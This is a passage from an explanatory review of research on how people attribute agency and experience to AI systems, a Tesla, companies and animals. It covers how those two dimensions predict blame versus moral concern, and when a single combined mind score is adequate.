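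The AI received only about 8% of the responsibility on average, and each extra point on a combined mind score predicted 3.8 percentage points more. When Joo separated the two dimensions, an extra point of agency predicted only 1.0 percentage point more, while an extra point of experience predicted 4.1. Experience ratings varied less than agency ratings, but even after allowing for that, experience had about three times the effect.

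Kawai and colleagues found something similar in their money game. Players who attributed more experience to the robot held it more responsible for failure, but perceived mind was not reliably linked to how responsible they held the computer. The study had only 48 players, so it is weak evidence by itself.

Joo's explanation is that an AI needs some grasp of other people's feelings to understand the harm it causes, so people see an unfeeling AI as less of a moral agent. The floor effect could also be responsible. Ratings of experience averaged 1.57 on a scale that starts at 1, so the people who gave higher ratings may have been those who took the idea of an AI with a mind seriously. These ratings would then be a better sign of a general belief in machine minds than ratings of agency, since people can credit almost any program with agency for making decisions. If so, the result fits a single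 dimension reasonably well.

Joo also ran an experiment in which some participants read that a vaccine-distribution AI was a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and had a dog. Describing AIs this way increased the blame they received. But such a description suggests both thinking and feeling, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

### What the two accounts predict for more capable machines

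Suppose a new AI system plans much better than its predecessors but shows no more sign of emotion. If people judge mind on a single dimension, the system should seem more able to suffer, more blameworthy and more worthy of protection. If they use two dimensions, its better planning could make it seem more blameworthy without making people care more about what happens to it. Current research on language models tends to assume two dimensions. For instance, *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* links perceived agency to responsibility and perceived experience to moral protection.

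The regressions for AIs give an intermediate result. When the other score is held constant, a 10-point increase in perceived agency goes with 2.8 more points of moral agency and 2.0 more points of moral patiency, while a 10-point increase in perceived experience goes with 2.6 more points of moral agency and 4.3 more points of moral patiency. An increase in perceived agency therefore seems to raise concern as well as blame, but it raises concern less than half as much as an equal increase in perceived experience.

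These figures are correlations among systems from 2024 or earlier, so they may be a poor guide to how people will react to later ones. The experiments with the fictional assistant Corion are better evidence of cause and effect, and their results are consistent with the correlations. Pauketat and colleagues found that descriptions of sentience raised moral consideration for AIs more than descriptions of autonomy did, while descriptions of autonomy raised perceived threat more.

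In the existing ratings, people assigned the Tesla a good deal of blame without matching concern for it. They gave it about as much moral agency as a chimpanzee but far less moral patiency than an ant. A single dimension can't easily explain why the car ranks so differently on the two judgments, though fear of accidents may explain part of the blame.

These judgments are about how machines seem to people, so people might ignore a machine that really could suffer or blame one that has no mind. Ladak and colleagues are particularly worried that blaming an AI could draw attention away from its makers. In Joo's first study, each extra point of perceived mind went with about 3 percentage points less responsibility for the company. However, participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among four parties, so any extra share for the AI had to reduce someone else's.

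### When a single score is enough

A single score can work very well when agency and experience rise together across the entities in a study, as they mostly do across animals. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study of how people think about the animals they eat. Each of 959 meat-eaters rated eight of 32 animals, from a housefly to a gorilla, on five experience capacities from the 2007 list and five agency capacities.

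The average of all ten correlated at 0.83 with how wrong participants thought it would be to eat the animal, so it explained about 69% of the differences among animals. The earlier study, with 71 Australian students, found a correlation of about 0.8. Jacobs and colleagues didn't test whether separate scores would predict more, but separate scores could have explained at most the remaining 31%, and some of that must be noise.

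Averaging is riskier when an experiment might change one kind of capacity more than another. In a second part of the same research, participants attributed somewhat less mind to a cow or lamb, averaged across 15 capacities, after reading that it would go to slaughter (d = 0.30). The average does not show whether they denied the animal's pain far more than its ability to plan, or the reverse.

Whether one score is enough depends as much on the moral question as on the entities being judged. One score is probably adequate for studying which beings people like, would save or think have souls, since the contrast added little to those judgments in 2007. It is also adequate as a rough control for whether one group of participants attributes more mind than another. It is a bad choice for comparing blame with protection, or for studying machines and companies, which often seem able to act but not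 to feel. Outside morality, Banks and Li found that perceived agency and perceived experience predicted different benefits that people expected from an AI companion.

Tzelios and colleagues argue that researchers should establish the structure of mind attribution before applying findings to policy. They mention decisions about life support, eating meat and the responsibility of machines. But their four studies didn't measure moral judgments, so they don't show whether a single score is good enough for those decisions.

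The safest approach is to ask several questions about each kind of capacity and then test whether the difference between agency and experience improves the prediction. If it doesn't, averaging the answers loses very little. The two kinds should count equally in that average unless there is a reason to favour one. Of the 18 capacities from 2007, 11 concern experience and seven concern agency, while three of Joo's five questions were about agency and two were about experience. A plain average of the answers therefore measures a slightly different "how much mind" in each study.

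Adding more dimensions is harder to justify at present. Malle's scale separates several kinds of capacity and has a well-documented factor structure, but the HRI Scale Database's *Dimensions of Mind Perception (MMP35)* (2025) lists no test of the scale's validity, such as whether its scores predict how people treat a robot.
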